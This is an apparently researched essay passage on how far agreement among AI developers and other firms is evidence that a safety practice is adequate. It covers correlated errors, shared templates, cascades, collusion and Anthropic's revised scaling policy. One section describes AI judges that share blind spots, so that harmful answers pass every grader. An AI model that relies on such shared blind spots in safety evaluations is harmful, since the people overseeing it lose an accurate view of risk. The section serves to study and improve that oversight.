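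Dellsén also works out when this holds in general. If experts who think for themselves would almost never agree on a false theory, a near-consensus is better evidence than unanimity whenever the ratio of its probability to that of unanimity is higher among experts judging a true theory for themselves than it is under groupthink. Dellsén restricts the argument to questions on which experts could plausibly be wrong, which would include whether most new safeguards are adequate but not whether the Earth is round.

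Firms that all agree on a safety practice may still disagree about related questions. In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén proves that such disagreement strengthens the case for an agreed claim if and only if the disagreement is more probable when the evidence justifies the claim than when it does not. He argues that this condition usually holds within a single field, because experts who agree on an unjustified theory probably agree too easily and so tend to agree on other things. The proof does not show that the condition holds, so a reviewer has to judge that case by case.

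In the shared-cause model, suppose that firms moved by a shared cause would disagree about where to set their capability thresholds a quarter as often as firms that judged independently. If the firms do disagree, the probability of a shared cause falls from 20% to about 6%. The ceiling then rises from 5 to 17, the ratio for five endorsements rises from 3.2 to 9, and the probability that the safeguard is adequate rises from 58% to 79%.

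### Larger groups and correlated errors

People who trust a judgment because many others share it often have in mind a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, its members judge independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority will be wrong in about one of every eight billion decisions.

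Few people believe that real electorates are so reliable. The implausible result comes mostly from assuming that voters' errors are independent. Errors can be correlated even if voters never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and heat or noise in the room as common causes that make people right or wrong together.

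The theorem can survive some correlation. According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017), Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes move together, is small enough. This is somewhat reassuring for an electorate in which most people never influence one another, but much less useful for twelve firms that may all hire from the same places and read the same research.

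Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which the correlation does not fade as the group grows. They imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating with each other. The advisers still see the same bank balance sheets and use the same theories, so if these are misleading, most advisers will be wrong. Suppose that 80% of such questions are easy, meaning each adviser is more likely to be right than wrong, and 20% are hard, meaning each is more likely to be wrong. As the government consults more advisers, the majority's chance of being right approaches 80% rather than 100%.

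Larger groups can even do worse. In another of their examples, each adviser is right 99% of the time on half the questions, which are easy, and 49% of the time on the other half, which are slightly misleading. A single adviser is therefore right 74% of the time. The majority in a very large group is right on practically every easy question and wrong on practically every misleading one, so it is right only about half the time. If every developer relied on the same slightly misleading test, asking more developers would make their majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

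### The effective number of judgments

A simple formula turns correlation into a number of judgments. Suppose that n firms each estimate what share of attacks gets past a safeguard, and that their errors all have the same variance, a measure of how large they tend to be. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average estimate is the variance of one estimate divided by n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of independent estimates that would give an average equally precise is therefore

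$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this effective number in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Twelve judgments correlated at 0.5 count as 12/6.5, or about 1.85, independent ones. A thirteenth would add about 0.01, and the total would stay below the limit of 1/r, which is 2 here, however many firms were added. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, also conclude that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

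Correlations of 0.5 or more between experts are common. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If their errors were also correlated at 0.60, the thirteen forecasters at *Time* would count as about 1.6 independent forecasters.

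The formula uses the correlation between errors, though, which can be lower than the correlation between answers. Two excellent forecasters give similar answers partly because both are close to the truth, so using the correlation between their answers could make the effective number too low.

Broomell and Budescu also modeled where the correlation between experts comes from, and found that a central factor is the correlation between the pieces of information available to them. Experts who rely on different information can therefore still agree for the same reason, if their information tends to support the same conclusion. Similarly, firms that attack a safeguard with differently worded prompts may in effect have run the same test.

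The effective number can also overstate what the agreement is worth, because r describes pairs of firms, while a shared cause can influence all of them at once. In the shared-cause model, two firms' endorsements of an inadequate safeguard have a correlation of only 0.23, so the formula counts twelve such firms as 3.4 judgments. One endorsement has a ratio of 1.77 in that model, so 3.4 independent judgments would have a ratio of about 6.9 (1.77 to the power of 3.4). The true ratio for twelve endorsements is 2.1, and the ceiling is 5. Where a single template or adviser could have influenced every firm, the reviewer should use the shared-cause model and treat the effective number as a rough check.

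### Estimates, guesses and ranges

The reviewer can count the firms that endorse a safeguard, but should decide which firms to include before looking at their positions. Otherwise someone may define the "leading" firms as the ones that agree.

A reviewer could estimate the endorsement rates, here 0.9 and 0.4, by giving each firm's testers a mixture of sound and deliberately weakened safeguards, without saying which is which, and counting how many of each they approve. Without such an experiment, or a record of past approvals and later failures, the rates are guesses. The starting probability, here 30%, could be the share of similar safeguards that have withstood outside attacks.

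Estimating the correlation between errors requires knowing the right answers. Economic forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, so *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) could measure the average dependence between professional forecasters' errors and use it to derive how fast the gains from averaging more forecasters shrink. But a safeguard against a rare catastrophe may go years without a clear result.

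The alternative is to ask people for an estimate. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of getting people to judge how strongly two things are related, and found that asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging answers from several people or several methods improves accuracy further, though each addition helps less. A reviewer could ask several outsiders separately and average their answers, although people may judge rare failures less well than the relationships in these experiments.

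The probability of a shared cause is usually the least certain input. Gunn and colleagues suspected that the rates they used for biased identity parades, which were below 1%, were too optimistic. Tracing where a practice came from can narrow the range, but some guesswork will remain. The reviewer should therefore repeat the calculation for several values, as in this table, which keeps the other inputs from the example.

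| Probability of a shared cause | Ceiling on the ratio | Five endorsements: ratio | Five endorsements: probability adequate | Twelve endorsements: ratio | Twelve endorsements: probability adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 58 | 96% | About 17,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 93% | 29 | 93% |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 81% | 6.4 | 73% |
| 20% | 5 | 3.2 | 58% | 2.1 | 48% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 40% | 1.3 | 35% |

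Raising the chance of a shared cause from zero to 1% weakens the evidence from twelve agreeing firms more than removing seven of them would. The number of firms is the easiest input to find out, but adding firms beyond the first few hardly changes the result.

A reviewer who puts the probability of a shared cause between 5% and 50% could report that five endorsements have a likelihood ratio between 1.6 and 10, which would raise a starting probability of 30% to between 40% and 81%. Reporting the ratio separately lets a reader with a different starting probability redo the last step. If the starting probability could be anything from 10% to 50%, the result could be anything from 15% to 91%, and the reviewer should report that range instead of its midpoint.

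It also helps to report how low the probability of a shared cause would have to be for the agreement to suffice. For five endorsements to raise the probability that the practice is adequate from 30% to 95%, the probability of a shared cause would have to be below about one in 300. A reviewer would find it hard to defend such a low figure for companies that read one another's safety frameworks.

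## Trace the practice to its sources and look for shared errors

On 15 June 2010 a committee of the US House of Representatives questioned the heads of five oil companies about their plans for responding to a large spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Eight weeks earlier an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had killed 11 workers, and a BP well was still leaking into the sea. BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had each given the committee a response plan of more than 500 pages.

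The House Energy and Commerce Committee had compared the five plans, and the transcript of its hearing, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010), contains the results. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said that 90% of the content was identical. One consultancy, The Response Group, had written all five. Four discussed protecting walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for millions of years. Three gave a phone number for the same scientist, who had died in 2005, four years before ExxonMobil filed its plan.

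The companies also claimed they could handle very large spills: 250,000 barrels a day in BP's plan, over 200,000 for Chevron and Shell, and over 150,000 for ExxonMobil. On the day of the hearing, the well was leaking an estimated 40,000 barrels a day or more, roughly a sixth of what BP had said it could handle, and BP was capturing about 15,000.

Before the accident, five major companies agreed on how to respond to a spill because their plans shared text from one consultancy. All five also relied on the Marine Spill Response Corporation for equipment, and on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Mississippi. Two weeks later, the chairmen wrote to the other four companies to ask what they would use for a spill of their own while that equipment was in use on BP's (Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response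 Plans*, 2010).

The executives pointed to the regulator as another common source. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that regulation prescribed much of the plans' content, including the models for projecting spills. He said the mention of walruses came from a larger study of marine mammals, and that many of the studies behind the plans were part of the regulator's own environmental statements. If so, the regulator's approval of those parts would not have been an independent check on them.

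The companies had a reasonable defence of the similarities. Tillerson said that nobody should be surprised by them because the industry relies on sharing resources, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (2010). A congressman added that hospitals probably have similar emergency plans too. Sharing seems to have worked for ordinary spills. The Coast Guard's review of the response found that the national system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, but that the accident had exposed deficiencies in planning for an uncontrolled release from an offshore drilling operation. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) summarises a report for the national commission on the spill as saying that industry and government had been completely unprepared for a major catastrophe.

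### How to count separate origins

A reviewer can often find this kind of dependence before an accident does. The work has four steps:

1. Date each firm's adoption. A firm that adopted a practice before anyone else had described it cannot have copied it, while a cluster of adoptions just after a conference or a new law suggests a common prompt.
2. Compare the wording, and look especially for shared mistakes. Two people working separately would both list sea turtles in a plan for the Gulf, because turtles live there. They would almost never both list walruses.
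3. Find out who wrote the practice, who advised on it and who supplies the equipment or data. This includes regulators whose guidance the firms followed and staff who moved from one firm to another.
4. Count the separate origins of each element of the practice. A firm may copy one part of a document and work out another part for itself.

The oil companies' spill plans amount to close to one independent source on almost everything that mattered. BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips all planned to respond to an uncontrollable blowout by activating the response plan and assembling a team of technical experts. One committee member did notice that ExxonMobil's appendix on dealing with the media, at 40 pages, was much longer than the other companies', while its plan for removing oil took up nine pages.

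Counting the origins of a practice is only a starting point, because a firm that copies a practice can still test it. Goldman pointed out that someone who starts from another person's reasons and looks hard for objections gives a real second opinion. So the reviewer should also ask what each firm did to check the practice before adopting it. The mention of walruses suggests that at four companies nobody had read at least that page carefully.

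### Where AI safety frameworks came from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023, sets out the idea behind the safety frameworks. It proposes that a developer state which dangerous capabilities it could not yet handle safely, what protections it would need, how it would test for those capabilities, when it would pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its word. METR supplied sample language for each part. Anthropic had published the first such policy on 19 September, but METR had already been consulting several parties on the idea, so we can't tell from the dates alone who took what from whom.

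Personal links also connected METR and Anthropic. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language in 2023. Karnofsky later led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR, sixteen of the twenty companies that have promised a framework did so at the summit, and the other four joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, plus IBM and Samsung, which had published other kinds of documents.

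Williams and Freund note that many of the later companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. METR has also written example frameworks, which it describes as illustrations, not recommendations, and it offers to help developers write their own. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

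According to Williams and Freund, legislators then used the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should define risk levels in terms of what a model can do.

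Treating support from nine companies, the independent research organisation METR, two American states and the European Union as separate evidence for capability thresholds would count the same idea several times. METR advised companies and a regulator, the companies drew on Anthropic, and the laws drew on the companies. Where the law requires companies to have a framework, having one is also no evidence of what they think of it. METR did not want regulators simply to copy company policies, and it expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

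For the general idea that certain capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, I would not be comfortable with any count much above one.

The details differ between developers. The four developers' thresholds for biological weapons use different baselines and describe different users, and xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmarks than most of the others. A reviewer who wants to know whether agreement supports a particular filter or test has to trace it to its sources separately.

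A common source can also lead firms to weaken their safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund were concerned that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, their agreement that pausing is unrealistic will also have one main source.

The same revision added a better kind of copying. Anthropic now commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective and the cost is similar. Adopting a safeguard for this reason would be some evidence that it works, because Anthropic would first have compared it with its own and found it better. Coady's objection to Goldman allows for this kind of selective following.

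### Why firms follow one another

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how a group can converge on a mistake even when every member has some evidence and reasons correctly. They called this an informational cascade.

Suppose twelve firms decide in turn whether to adopt a safeguard that has a 50% chance of being adequate. Each firm runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. It can see earlier firms' decisions but not their test results, and if its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

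The first firm adopts the safeguard if its test is favorable. If the second firm also adopts it, its test must have been favorable too. The third firm can work this out, so even if its own test is unfavorable, it has two favorable results against one and adopts the safeguard. Others therefore can't infer the third firm's test result from its decision. Every later firm is in the same position.

All twelve firms tested the safeguard, but only the first two tests affected the outcome. The likelihood ratio for the twelve adoptions is therefore (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. If every firm had followed its own test, it would be about 26,000. If the safeguard is inadequate, about seven of the ten later firms will have seen an unfavorable result and adopted the safeguard anyway.

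A cascade is easy to break because little evidence supports it. A firm whose test was right 90% of the time would trust its own unfavorable result over the two tests behind everyone else's decision. Publishing test results along with decisions would stop the cascade from forming. Frontier developers publish some results, so they know more about each other's evidence than the firms in this example do.

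Firms may also copy without weighing any evidence. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations that are unsure what works tend to imitate others they regard as successful or legitimate. They also argued that organisations grow alike under pressure from governments and other powerful bodies, and because professionals with the same training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. All of this could apply to AI developers, who are very unsure which tests work, hire from one another and have had a summit and new laws to respond to.

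A reviewer can tell a cascade from plain imitation by asking each firm for the tests it ran before it adopted the practice. Firms in a cascade will have run tests, and pooling the results could settle whether the practice is adequate, whereas firms that only imitated others may have no results to pool.

### When a template spreads because it is good

A defender of the firms could reply that good templates spread further than bad ones. If firms compare the available options and can recognise the best, wide adoption is some evidence of quality, even if they all copied the same template.

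This is a fair point, and a reviewer can check whether it applies. Firms that chose a template for its quality should be able to name the alternatives they rejected and explain why. They should also have tested the template and changed the parts that failed. It would also help if some adopters had no ties to the template's author, or had given up a competing approach of their own. The oil companies' plans do badly on this test, since anyone who had compared them closely with an alternative would probably have noticed the mistaken references to walruses.

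The evidence on AI frameworks is mixed. The differences between developers' thresholds show that they have adapted the template. But METR designed the template to appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. That was a sensible way to get companies to take a first step, and it also gives the idea a good chance of spreading whether or not the frameworks keep risk at an acceptable level. METR, the idea's main promoter, wrote at the time that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks from AI.

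### Separate work, same mistakes

Firms that developed a practice separately may still make related errors. The best-known evidence comes from software. Engineers had hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions at once and take the majority's answer. Much of the expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

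In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They had 27 students at two universities write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

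Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if each had failed independently at its own observed rate. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from one another, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

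Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still be useful. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes another experiment, which found less overlap. Its twenty programs had 61 distinct faults, of which under 12% were correlated. Only two of the shared faults were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. A reviewer who traced the programs to their sources could have found that they shared this specification.

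Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate work can fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so anyone who writes the program is more likely to get those wrong. The same reasoning applies to reviewers who look for hazards. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a given hazard. If two reviewers work separately, the probability that both miss it is θ², and the average over all hazards is

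$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much hazards differ in difficulty. It is zero only if all hazards are equally hard to spot.

Suppose that 90% of hazards are easy to spot and 10% are hard, and that each reviewer has a 0.1% chance of missing an easy one and a 10% chance of missing a hard one. On average, a reviewer misses 1.09% of hazards. If reviewers' misses were independent across all hazards, two reviewers would both miss about 0.012% of them. They actually both miss about 0.1%, which is 8.4 times as many, because a hazard that the first reviewer misses has a 92% chance of being hard, and the second reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a hard one too. Five reviewers all miss a hazard about 6,500 times as often as they would if their misses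 were independent.

The second reviewer is still well worth having, because adding one cuts the share of missed hazards by a factor of 11. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the share would have fallen by a factor of 92. But if there are hazards that every reviewer is certain to miss, adding reviewers of the same kind won't catch them.

Reviewers of a different kind might. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between leaving software teams to differ by chance and forcing them to differ, for example by making them use different programming languages. Ideally, each team's program is strong where the others are weak. Suppose that one reviewer misses half of the hazards with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 0.001, and that a second reviewer, who uses another method, has the opposite weakness. Each misses about 5% of hazards,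 many more than the similar reviewers in the first example. Yet both miss the same hazard only once in 10,000 times, a tenth as often as those reviewers did.

Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. AI developers face a similar trade-off. If firms stop sharing information about attacks to keep their judgments independent, each may miss attacks that another has already seen.

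When failures are very rare, experiments can't measure how independent the errors are. Butler and Finelli make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. It applies at least as strongly to safeguards against catastrophes, where even one joint failure would be unacceptable.

### When AI models do the grading

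The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with N-version programming again now that AI models can write code cheaply. Developers also increasingly use AI models to judge the output of other models, which creates a less visible way for firms to share errors. Two developers could design and run their own tests of a safeguard without communicating, but if each uses an AI model to decide which answers were harmful, both may overlook the same harmful answers.

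Models from different companies make the same mistakes surprisingly often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When models judged weaker models, they also marked wrong answers as correct if they would have made the same mistake.

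Several studies calculate the effective number of judgments for panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide how pairs of statements are logically related. *SynthAVE* (2026) concerns labels for online shopping, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers.

| Study | Panel | Average correlation between errors | Effective number of judgments |
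|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three frontier models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models in the table came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a second dataset, about safety, they were right only 71% of the time, and their errors were even more correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between companies as within one, so using models from different companies hardly helped. Adding weaker models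 did help, because their errors were different.

A panel with a low effective number can still do better than any of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. But in Kohli's study, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

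Kohli also checked whether the models were failing together because they found the same questions hard. The panel was right on 72% of the main set of questions, compared with about 94% if the models had voted independently. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much 100 people disagreed about each question, explained only 7% of that gap, or 14% on a finer scale. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, whose theory depends on how hard a question is for the models, but it means that people cannot rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict where AI graders will fail together.

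A reviewer should therefore ask which model graded each firm's tests, and have people regrade a random sample of the answers that all the graders passed. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. At that rate, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include a mistake. If the graders shared an error on one answer in 1,000, the reviewer would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

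## Check what each firm gains by agreeing

Firms that share no template, adviser or blind spot can still agree that a practice is adequate because each of them profits from saying so. The reviewer should ask whether each firm would have endorsed the practice even if it were inadequate. If so, that firm's endorsement is not evidence that the practice is adequate. The firm may still be sincere, since people often believe what is in their interest to believe.

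Usually the answer lies somewhere between yes and no, and the firm's costs give a rough idea of where. Suppose that a stronger safeguard would cost a firm $50 million a year and would remove the risk that its present one leaves. A failure would cost the firm $2 billion in lawsuits and lost sales. If the firm considers only its own money, it keeps the present safeguard whenever

$$p \times 2{,}000 < 50$$

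where p is the firm's estimate of the yearly probability of failure and the amounts are in millions of dollars. By keeping the safeguard, the firm reveals only that it puts p below 2.5%. If the acceptable level is 0.1%, that hardly helps. The calculation also leaves out any harm to outsiders, which is why common practice is a poor guide where strangers bear the harm.

If the stronger safeguard cost only $500,000, a firm that looked into it and turned it down would reveal that it estimated p to be below 0.025%, well under the acceptable level. The reviewer should therefore find out what the next stronger safeguard would have cost, because a firm's refusal to pay for an expensive one provides little evidence about the risk.

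### Collusion, shared interest and rivalry

Firms may collude by agreeing not to do better. Each may instead find the same weak practice profitable without ever discussing it with the others. Or each may prefer a stronger practice but fear losing customers to competitors if it adopts one alone. In all three cases, an outsider sees a whole industry using one safeguard. Because the firms' choices share a cause, there is a limit to how much evidence their agreement can provide that the safeguard is adequate, however many firms agree.

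How firms would respond to a rule requiring all of them to do more can help show why they agree on a weak practice. Firms held back only by rivalry should welcome the rule, because it wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. Firms that simply find the weak practice profitable should oppose it, as should firms that collude. Collusion also tends to leave traces, such as meetings, shared dates and identical excuses, and it can collapse quickly when an outsider shows that firms could do more.

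### Carmakers who agreed not to do better

On 10 January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under antitrust law. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing equipment to control air pollution from cars. In 1955 the companies had agreed to share their patents on such equipment for free. That could spread a good device faster, but it also meant no company could get ahead of the others by inventing one.

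The government's account of events in California shows that the carmakers' agreement was weak evidence. In early 1964 they told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices made by outside suppliers, which under state law made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

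An official who consulted the four competitors that spring would have heard the same answer from each. All of them would have given it whether or not it was true, since an earlier date would have cost them money. The suppliers stood to gain from an earlier date, and they had working devices to show.

The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine, so the allegations never went to trial. The settlement prohibited them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and opened their patents to other manufacturers. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards, so officials were more likely to hear each company's own view.

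A European case half a century later is better established because the companies admitted their part. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

The companies' engineers met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills, and shared an understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each could then be confident that the others would not try to clean the exhaust better than the law required, although the technology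 to do so was available.

The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It did not find that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software used to cheat emissions tests. It also told them that some of their cooperation raised no concerns, including work on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and common quality standards for the fluid.

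The reviewer can use the same distinction between an agreed minimum and an agreed maximum. Firms that agree on a minimum are still free to do better, so any firm that stops there has chosen to. An agreed maximum removes that choice, so a firm's compliance with it is not evidence that the maximum is enough. But an agreed maximum is hard to detect from outside. The German companies' cars looked like the products of fierce competitors, and the case depended heavily on one of the companies reporting the others.

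### A code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry lost public trust. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice that every member had to sign. Most of the largest chemical companies in the United States therefore openly endorsed the same practices.

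King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether companies that signed the code performed better. They used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how harmful it is. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the code began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

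King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties. A company could gain respectability by signing and leave the expensive work to others, because the association did not expel companies that fell short. The dirtiest companies had the most to gain from a better reputation. Someone who took a signature as a sign of a cleaner company would have been slightly worse off than someone who ignored it.

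Companies that join a code may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their pollution, which makes the two groups hard to compare. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this problem by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants, and still found about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution at the members' plants. But a companion study by the same researchers found that the code had cut accidents by more than two-thirds. The difference makes sense if companies respond to what could hurt them, because an explosion damages the owner's plant and makes the news, while a steady release of chemicals mostly affects the neighbors. So a reviewer should not assume that a code that reduces one danger also reduces another.

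### Why nuclear operators inspected one another

American nuclear operators had a stronger reason to want the truth about each other. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, they believed another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country. Federal law also required all of them to help pay for a major accident at any one plant. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

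INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, regularly visit and grade each plant. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a yearly meeting, and a bad grade can raise the operator's insurance costs. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, described the system in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

These inspectors gain little by agreeing. An operator that overlooks a fault at another firm's plant avoids an awkward conversation but puts its own business at risk. Because that possible loss is far larger than the awkwardness, the earlier calculation implies that an inspector who approves a plant thinks the risk is low.

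INPO was willing to be harsh. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's response was inadequate, and the company's president and chief executive both left within months.

Rees also emphasised that INPO could count on the government regulator to step in if an operator ignored it. American plants became more reliable during the 1980s, but the regulator had also tightened its rules, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer review. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes them hard for outsiders to use. Its inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

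AI developers share this interest only in part. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring strict regulation for all of them, but they also compete for the same customers. A developer that helps a rival fix a safeguard makes that rival a stronger competitor, and it might even gain business if the rival had a small accident. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by making another operator safer.

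### Anthropic's change of policy

Frontier developers cite competition as a reason for not promising more. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (24 February 2026), Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The difference between what the policy recommends for developers and what Anthropic itself promises is largest for the most capable models. For AI that could replace Anthropic's own research staff at a competitive cost, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic promises research projects on security, comprehensive records of its AI development and published reports on the risks, but it does not promise to meet the recommended standard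 alone.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but together they produce a result they all want to avoid. The total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

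Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that government action had been slow. It also said that some of the protections might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest of its security levels for model weights as not currently possible.

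The old commitment was never fully unconditional. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, also notes that the commitment had exceptions, but concedes that readers could easily get the impression of a binding promise. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them, and it now starts with weaker ones that it may raise.

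Appendix A of version 3.4, from July 2026, sets out when competitors' conduct would commit it to more:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
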